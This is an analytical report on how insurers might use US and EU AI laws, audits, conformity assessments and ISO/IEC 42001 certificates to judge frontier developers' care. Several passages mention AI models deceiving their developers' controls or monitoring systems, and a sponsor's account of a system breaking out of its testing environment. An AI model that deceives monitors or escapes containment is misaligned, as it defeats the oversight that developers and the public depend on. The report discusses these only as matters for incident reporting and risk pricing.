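Insurers price most risks from records of past losses, but they have few such records for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that mandatory reporting can supply the missing data, and use cyber insurance to show what happens without it. Early cyber policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report those breaches and insurers could count them. Companies did not disclose most other attacks, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

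The state AI laws will eventually produce a little data of this kind. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so insurers will see yearly summaries with the developers' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, but not the cost of the damage. If six developers filed a total of three reports in a year, an insurer could estimate that a developer has an incident every two years on average, but with only three events, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

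The definition also leaves out most near misses. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An event that hurts nobody counts only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Incident reports are less useful for judging one developer's care, even if the insurer can get them. Serious incidents are rare, so luck strongly affects who has one, and a developer can report only what it notices. Suppose a careful developer's models deceive its monitoring systems four times a year and it catches three, while a careless developer's models do so ten times and it catches two. The careful developer files more reports, so an insurer that charged more for each report would punish it for watching its models closely and give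 both developers a reason to watch less.

An insurer can ask each applicant for copies of every report it has filed, because the exemptions restrict what agencies release but don't stop developers from sharing their own reports. The insurer could later check the applicant's answer against the agency's dated copies, although it might need a court's help to obtain them. How quickly the developer noticed each problem and what it changed afterwards would be better evidence of care than the number of incidents.

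### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), would give insurers more evidence than the state laws do. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no later step.

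The bill divides developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers, those with over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the past three years, would also have to publish a framework and have an outside auditor check each year that they follow it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer comply by writing whatever they chose.

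The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate and whether the developer follows them. It would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would have another seven to state whether the response was good enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to file a supplementary report within seven days. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

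The supplementary report could be the most valuable part for an insurer, because a yearly certificate doesn't cover the months after the audit. A policy could require the developer to forward every supplementary report within a day, and let the insurer suspend cover for a new model until the IVO accepted the correction. Anyone could check the dates to see whether the developer had complied.

The standard that the IVO applies is less helpful to insurers. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring users $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. It would pass easily, since the expected harm is only $100 million. But the benefits to users do not reduce the claims on the developer's insurer, which would still face a 1% chance of paying out its whole limit. A model with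 a 0.01% chance of the same disaster would also pass, so the result would not help the insurer tell the two risks apart.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over its policyholder's right to sue others who were at fault. If an IVO carelessly approved a dangerous model and the developer's insurer paid out $300 million after a disaster, the bill would prevent the insurer from recovering any of it from the IVO, which would risk its licence but little money.

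The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody were hurt. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, describes an advanced system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. The bill would probably make that reportable. Under the state definitions, it would depend on whether someone was injured or the model had used deception. Near misses are more common than disasters, so the federal reports would give insurers usable figures sooner.

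Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web that month, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order without going to court first. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Without licences, an insurer would have to check each evaluator's competence itself, and two developers with favourable reports might have passed very different tests.

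### Evidence that the government keeps

The federal government may already hold better evidence about some models than any of these documents contain. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result amounts to licensing, although the order disclaims this. It cites two interventions: in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

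By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). An insurer therefore cannot look up which tests officials ran on a model or how it performed. The developer may know some of the results but might not be free to share them. A model's release after 30 days also doesn't prove that it passed any test. Officials may have found no problem, found one and accepted it, or lacked the time to look properly.

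Government interventions are easier for insurers to use. An insurer could ask on its application form whether, in the past two years, any agency has asked the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The answer can be checked against dated letters, and a developer that answers falsely could lose its cover. However, the government can restrict a model for trade or foreign policy reasons, so an intervention is only weak evidence that the developer was careless.

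### What compliance proves in a lawsuit

American courts ordinarily treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it, because a statute usually sets a minimum and a reasonable company may have to do more. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose legal summaries courts often follow, sets out this rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. In claims over defective products, compliance is relevant only to the risks that the safety law was meant to reduce. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, so complying with it would do little to help a developer whose chatbot gave one user dangerous medical advice.

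The state frontier laws leave this rule in place. All three provide that their duties add to those under other laws rather than replace them. After a catastrophe, a developer could show that it had followed its framework, but victims could still argue that the framework was inadequate. The statutes set no minimum level of testing that the developer could cite in its defense.

Breaking one of these laws could hurt a developer in court more than obeying it helps. Many American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It is unclear whether they will apply this rule to laws that mostly require disclosure. Even if they don't, an insurer should expect victims' lawyers to read the developer's framework, which is a public record of what the developer thought necessary, and any Illinois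 audit report, which may list times the developer departed from it.

Some legislators want to give verification more weight than this. Most of what follows comes from a CSIS report funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model.

Connecticut has gone furthest in practice. Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-100 on 2 June 2026. Section 47 lets the state license up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot that begins on 1 July 2027. The state sets the safety outcomes, and the IVOs develop technical criteria and check whether particular AI deployments meet them. Participation is voluntary. A business whose deployment passes can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit, and the law defines how much weight it carries.

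Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, would offer much more protection from liability. Verification by an independent verification organization (IVO) would create a presumption that the business is not liable for the kinds of harm the IVO checked for. A victim could overcome it only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the IVO, or concealment of a serious risk discovered later, so proving ordinary carelessness would not be enough. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given certified systems a safe harbour from liability.

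These rules would affect an insurer's costs very differently. Suppose again that a developer has a 4% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm, and that courts would hold it liable half the time, so the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. The probabilities below are invented, because no court has yet applied any of these rules to a frontier developer.

| Legal effect of compliance or verification | Assumed chance of liability after harm | Insurer's expected yearly payout |
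|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $2.0m |
| Relevant evidence (ordinary US rule) | 45% | $1.8m |
| Defined weight as evidence (Connecticut) | 40% | $1.6m |
| Presumption against liability (Ohio's HB 628) | 5% | $0.2m |
| Complete safe harbour (the strongest reading of SB 813) | 0% | $0, plus legal costs |

Expected harm is $4 million a year in every row. Under Ohio's rule, an insurer could cut a verified developer's premium by about 90% even if it thought verification prevented no accidents. Nearly every developer would seek verification to get that discount, so insurers could learn little more from it than from a compulsory certificate.

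Ohio's exceptions could also leave some victims unpaid. To defeat the presumption, a victim would have to prove that the developer acted wrongly on purpose, lied to the IVO or hid a known risk. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate harm, and an insurer may be able to void a policy if the developer told it the same lie. The evidence that wins the lawsuit could therefore free the insurer from paying, leaving the victim to depend on the developer's own assets, which may not be enough after a catastrophe.

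### Federal preemption

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had preempted the three frontier laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

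The pending proposals could change this. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to CSIS, the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while leaving states free to regulate use and deployment. CSIS thinks the duties in Illinois and New York are close to the line between the two, and that Connecticut's voluntary pilot is less likely to be preempted. Obernolte and the other sponsors present the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company told critics that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

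An insurer's exposure would depend on which state laws Congress overrode. If Congress overrode only the disclosure laws, victims could still sue for negligence, and the insurer would get whatever documents the federal law required in place of the state ones. If Congress also barred negligence claims under state law, the insurer's expected payouts would fall sharply, whether or not developers became more careful.

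A policy that only requires the developer to "comply with SB 53" could lose much of its effect partway through its term if Congress preempted the state law. The insurer can avoid this by writing the duties into the policy itself. The policy would require the developer to follow the attached version of the framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report any event on a defined list within 72 hours. The developer would then owe these duties under the contract even if states could no longer require them.

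## EU conformity assessment and ISO/IEC 42001 certification

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements that some AI systems must meet before anyone can sell them in the EU. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets them. In most cases the company that made the system does the assessment. In a few cases an outside body does it and can test the system, which goes further than the yearly audit in Illinois. General-purpose models do not go through this procedure. Some AI companies also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard with no special status under the Act.

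### Which systems need an assessment

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside assessment under EU product law, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I). A system is usually also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, justice and elections.

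The rules for Annex III were to start in August 2026 and those for Annex I a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Who assesses it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
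| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other biometric system | A notified body (Annex VII) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | Nobody, though the Commission's AI Office supervises the developer | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

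The Omnibus moved machinery out of these rules and into a separate regime. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

A system that goes on sale before the relevant start date does not have to comply until the provider significantly changes its design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without an assessment, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 would need one. An underwriter who finds no conformity documents for a system should first ask when it went on sale and what the provider has changed since.

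A frontier developer that sells a chatbot or access to its model is usually not the provider of a high-risk system. If a software company builds a hiring tool on the model, that company is the provider and has to carry out the assessment. It also needs a written agreement with the developer on the information and technical access it will get for the assessment. If a customer turns a finished general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in this way.

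These rules could give insurers of deployers some evidence about the developer's care. An underwriter could ask a hiring-software company for its agreement with the developer and for everything the developer supplied under it. A short list of known failure modes could mean that the model is very reliable or that the developer did not look hard for failures, so the underwriter would also need to see how the developer tested the model.

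### Self-assessment under Annex VI

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the legal text, sets out three checks for the provider to make. The makers of a hiring tool would carry them out as follows.

The company first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing data and risks, reporting serious incidents and deciding which staff are accountable. It then compares the tool's technical documentation with the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

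If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to read the file before the tool goes on sale.

The EU declaration of conformity is easy to use in a contract because it names the system, is dated and signed, and makes the provider legally responsible for compliance. For most Annex III systems, a copy will be in a public database. But the declaration is the provider's own statement, and a careless provider can easily sign one. A national authority may ask for the technical documentation later, but it can fine the provider for breaking the high-risk rules only if it finds a breach. Those fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

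The file behind the declaration is much more informative, because it must contain the test results and the risk assessment. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale, twice as long as the American state laws require developers to keep unredacted documents. An insurer could ask to see the file before quoting and have an engineer repeat some of the tests.

The Act also gives insurers a figure they can write into a policy. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Suppose a provider declares that its tool for screening job applicants wrongly rejects 3% of qualified candidates. The insurer could make that figure a condition of cover and test the tool every six months on a fixed set of applications. If the tool wrongly rejected 9%,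 there would be little room to dispute that the condition had been breached. A provider that expects such tests might declare a more cautious figure, but the insurer could still use it to price the policy.

Small firms, which buy much of the specialist AI insurance now on sale, may give underwriters less documentation from which to judge their care. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way, and lets smaller firms use a shorter form for technical documentation. These simplifications do not lower the level of protection the Act requires.

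A provider can also decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system. An insurer could ask for that document too, and weak reasons may suggest that the provider doesn't take the rules seriously.

### Assessment by a notified body

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out outside assessments. *Annex VII*, the European Commission's copy of the procedure, divides the body's work into examining the quality management system, examining the technical documentation, and carrying out surveillance afterwards.

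The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another. The body examines the written procedures and gives a reasoned decision. It then examines the documentation for the particular system and can get full access to the data used to train and test that system. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

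If a notified body finds the system compliant, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I product. The provider must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body audits the provider periodically, may visit the places where staff design and test the system, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

This is much better evidence of care than a self-assessment, because a body that can run its own tests has to sign off on the result. An insurer can check the certificate's number and expiry date in the EU database, and could require the provider to report any suspension within a day. It can also check whether the body that issued the certificate is competent for the technology. Under the Omnibus, member states designate each body for specific types of system, with one code for systems built on general-purpose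 or generative models and another for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body without the first code should not certify a product built on a large language model.

Few frontier developers will need such a certificate. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. It requires the Commission to delegate the work to notified bodies. But this rule excludes AI in regulated products, and biometrics is the only Annex III area that can require an outside assessment. The rule therefore applies mostly to systems such as a developer's own emotion-recognition software, and would not cover the model that most of the developer's customers use.

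Outside assessment of biometric systems may also become rarer as the EU's standards improve. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a notified body where harmonised standards are missing, where the provider has not followed them in full, or where the Commission has restricted the relevant part of a standard. Once standards cover every requirement, a provider that follows them all can assess its own system. A similar option exists for some regulated products. An insurer that gives a discount for notified-body certificates might then find that careful providers no longer have them, because following the standards is cheaper.

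### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the result and, if it approves, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the corresponding part of the law.

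The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard for quality management gets no presumption that its system is accurate. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the system does not comply with the law.

Most of the standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The two organisations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

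CEN and CENELEC have now finished one of the standards, on quality management, which circulated as a draft, prEN 18286, in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that they adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. The other standards were still in development as of October 2026.

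CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as setting quality management requirements for AI system providers in any sector. The standard matches Article 17, so a provider that follows it can presume that its procedures comply. It does not set a maximum error rate for a hiring tool or a minimum number of attacks a system must withstand. If the rules for biometric systems applied today, a single published standard would not be enough for self-assessment, and every provider of these systems would need a notified body.

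Companies that must follow the coming standards can help write them through national standards bodies, so insurers may also want to know how strict the standards are likely to be. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

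### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

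The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will identify and measure systemic risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It must always consider four systemic risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory chooses its own limits but must express them in measurable terms. If a model exceeds the limits, the signatory may not release it until it has reduced the risk.

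The AI Office receives much more than the public does. A signatory sends it the full framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on sale, the signatory also sends a Model Report, which explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and describes its test results and safeguards. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the signatory supplies an interim version and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Signatories normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercially sensitive details.

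An underwriter would learn more from a Model Report than from almost any other document developers now produce. The report includes findings from independent external evaluators, who must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. An insurer could require the developer to send it the full report on the same day the developer sends it to the AI Office. The insurer would then have a dated record of what the developer knew before any loss occurred.

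The Code's incident rules also cover more than the American state laws. Theft of a model's weights can count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and the signatory must report it within five days of learning of it. These reports are not public either, so an insurer has to get copies from the developer.

Another commitment concerns the underwriter's worry that managers will override the safety team. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities to named parts of the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. The report includes a detailed checklist for the first requirement. An insurer could turn this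 checklist into application questions, such as who can stop a release and how often that person has done so. The second question is more useful because every developer can name someone with the authority to stop a release.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. But according to a recital in the European Union's Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards can grant that presumption, and European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. An insurer should therefore treat a signature as a promise to follow certain procedures, and could ask for the documents those procedures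 produce.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it runs its AI work. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that certifiers assess this system, not the competence of any individual. They also do not certify models.

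ISACA's *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act* notes that the standard has the same structure as those that many companies already use for security and quality. Its requirements are in seven clauses:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives and a method for assessing risks and effects on people |
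| 7. Support | Provide staff, training and records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and act on them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have senior managers review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes |

Annex A adds 38 controls in nine areas, including data, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. An organisation compares its controls with this list and records in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it has left out the rest. Under one control, the organisation documents the measures it has chosen for verifying and validating AI systems and its own criteria for using them. A developer that spends three months attacking a model before release and one that runs automated tests for an afternoon could both satisfy this control, if each did what it had written down.

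The organisation also chooses the scope of its certification, which can cover one product, one office or everything it does. A competent auditor will not look far outside that scope. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers could not infer anything from the certificate about the company's dozens of other AI services.

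Certification audits follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate, but a credible plan to correct minor ones is enough. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before it expires.

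Suppose a developer made 40 model updates in a year and skipped its own safety review for four of them. An auditor who picked five updates at random would have a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four. With a sample of ten, the chance would be 70%. An insurer would therefore benefit from knowing how many records the auditor examined. The certificate does not show this number, and the full audit report is more likely to include it.

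ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. This should make certificates easier to compare, since a two-day audit by someone who knows only information security would no longer meet the rules. The rules bind only certifiers that seek accreditation, in which a national body checks the certifier's competence. Anyone can issue a certificate without accreditation, so an insurer that relies on ISO/IEC 42001 should specify in the policy that the certifier must be accredited to certify against that standard.

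### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before the new rules for certifiers appeared. The company's help page on certifications lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, which connects businesses' software to its models. The page directs users of consumer plans elsewhere and does not mention the training of new models, tests for dangerous capabilities or release decisions.

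Other public records add little. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry association's register, shows that the company has had an ISO/IEC 42001 listing since 21 October 2025, but it lists no certifier, scope or product names. Anthropic makes the certificate available through its Trust Center, and the certificate's scope statement determines what auditors examined.

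An underwriter should read the certificate and the statement of applicability before giving any credit for them. If the scope covers only services for business customers, the certificate has no direct bearing on a claim by the family of someone who used a consumer chatbot. If the scope covers how the company runs its products but not how it trains them, the certificate is weak evidence about a fault introduced in training. An insurer could write the required scope into the policy, for example by naming the teams that train, test and release models. It would also need to forbid the developer from narrowing that scope at the next renewal.

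### Why the certificate does not establish conformity with the AI Act

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. European bodies wrote EN 18286 for this purpose instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that standards for the Act should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and should concern individual AI systems and products. Existing international standards tend to focus on the organisation and the risks to its objectives. A bank could, for example, rate a biased credit-scoring tool as a low risk because few rejected applicants would complain, but the Act would require it to consider the harm to the applicants.

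ISO/IEC 42001 does include an assessment of effects on individuals and society, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. But it lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The law firm Freshfields warns that organisations can adapt the standard to their needs, which may limit its usefulness for complying with binding law. Freshfields also notes that the standard does not cover the Act's duties on conformity assessment, the CE mark and reporting to authorities, or its ban on certain AI practices. But some of the standard's broader governance requirements, such as demonstrated commitment from top management, have no equivalent in the Act.

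A developer could therefore pass its ISO audit while selling an unlawful system, or comply with the Act without any certificate. The EU technical file for a hiring tool contains results for that tool, while the ISO certificate shows that an auditor found a working set of procedures on certain dates. The procedures matter more to an insurer that covers every product a company will release over the next year, because most of those products do not yet exist. The record of older ISO certificates gives some evidence on whether such procedures reduce losses.

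### The new product liability rules

Complying with the AI Act gives a developer only limited protection from claims for damages. Breaking the Act could expose the developer to many more claims because of the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law.

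Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so someone injured by a device that contains a frontier developer's model might be able to sue the developer as well as the device maker. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data used only for work. They cannot use the directive to claim for discrimination or purely financial losses, which leaves out much of the harm that a hiring or credit-scoring tool might do.

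The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. This is hard with AI because the company holds the evidence. Article 10 therefore lets a court presume a defect in certain cases, such as when the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law that was meant to protect against the kind of damage they suffered. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it has to produce the evidence to do so.

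Suppose an AI system in a medical device gives a patient the wrong dose, and the system kept no logs. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. The directive's recitals give missing logs, where the law requires them, as an example of a breach that supports the presumption. The patient would no longer have to explain what went wrong inside the software.

The requirement has to be mandatory, so departing from the Code of Practice or losing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not trigger the presumption. It is unclear whether courts will treat the Act's duties for general-purpose models as product safety requirements. The requirements for high-risk systems probably qualify, but they do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then a victim would have to rely on other safety laws, such as the existing rules for medical devices.

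The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to comply with an order to disclose relevant evidence, which a court can issue once a victim presents a plausible case. An insurer could therefore lose a case over a sound product because its policyholder deleted the test results. This gives insurers reason to require developers to keep these records for at least ten years, the normal time limit for claims under the directive.

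### Why a breach can be stronger evidence than compliance

The directive contains no matching presumption for manufacturers that comply. A court considers safety requirements along with other circumstances when it decides whether a product is defective, and can find a fully compliant product defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the law required the feature that caused the harm, but this will rarely help an AI developer, because the Act seldom dictates a particular design.

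Insurers may also learn more about a developer's care from an official finding of a breach than from a declaration of conformity, because nearly every provider will sign a declaration and few will be found in breach.

To see how these two effects combine, suppose there are 1,000 developers, half careful and half careless. The figures here are invented, since no court has yet applied the presumption to an AI developer. Each careful developer has a 2% chance per year of causing $100 million of harm, and each careless one has a 6% chance. Authorities find a breach at 2% of the careful developers and 10% of the careless ones. When a developer causes harm, courts hold it liable 50% of the time if authorities have found no breach and 80% of the time if they have.

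| | Careful developers | Careless developers | Average chance of harm | Chance of liability | Insurer's expected yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breach found | 490 | 450 | 3.9% | 50% | $1.96m |
| Breach found | 10 | 50 | 5.3% | 80% | $4.27m |

The average across all 1,000 is $2.10 million. A clean record therefore justifies a discount of about 7%, while a finding doubles the expected payout. Most of that increase comes from the finding's effect on liability in court. Without that effect, the expected payout for the second group would be $2.67 million.

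Some findings will be easy to use in an insurance policy. Under the Omnibus, when the AI Office decides that a developer has broken the rules for systems built on the developer's own model, it must publish the decision, the developer's name and any penalty. It must also publish any commitments it makes binding on a developer in return for closing a case. An insurer could require the developer to report any such decision or commitment within five days, and reserve the right to raise the premium or demand a correction. The AI Office would not give the insurer the evidence behind the decision, because it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

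A finding can still mislead an underwriter. Authorities may investigate the best-known developers first, so an obscure company with no findings may never have faced an inspection. Some breaches, such as a late entry in the database, have little to do with the chance of injury and would not support the presumption of a defect. A developer that has just paid a large fine may also become more careful than its competitors. The insurer should then charge less for future harm but still expect claims from products the developer has already sold.

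## How accurate developers' published safety documents have been

Most of the documents that US and EU laws require are developers' own accounts of their conduct, so an insurer that relies on them needs to know how often they are accurate. Outsiders have checked only a few against what was happening inside the company. Researchers have more often scored how much the documents disclose or promise.

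### Scores for disclosure and promises

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, whose average score was 40 out of 100. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed some indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Openness about training data may help an insurer judge copyright claims, but the insurer learns little from it about whether a developer tests its models properly before release.

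*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scores the promises in 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Without such a limit, an insurer would struggle to show that a developer had taken more risk than it said it would.

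The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, comes closer to scoring conduct in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including results on outside safety benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control far more capable systems. The experts worked mainly from public information and companies' answers to a survey, so they could not check whether staff followed the written procedures.

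None of these studies includes data on losses, and a sample of eight or 13 companies would be too small to show whether those with higher scores have fewer claims.

### METR's check of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The most thorough comparison of a published safety document with internal records concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its AI capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

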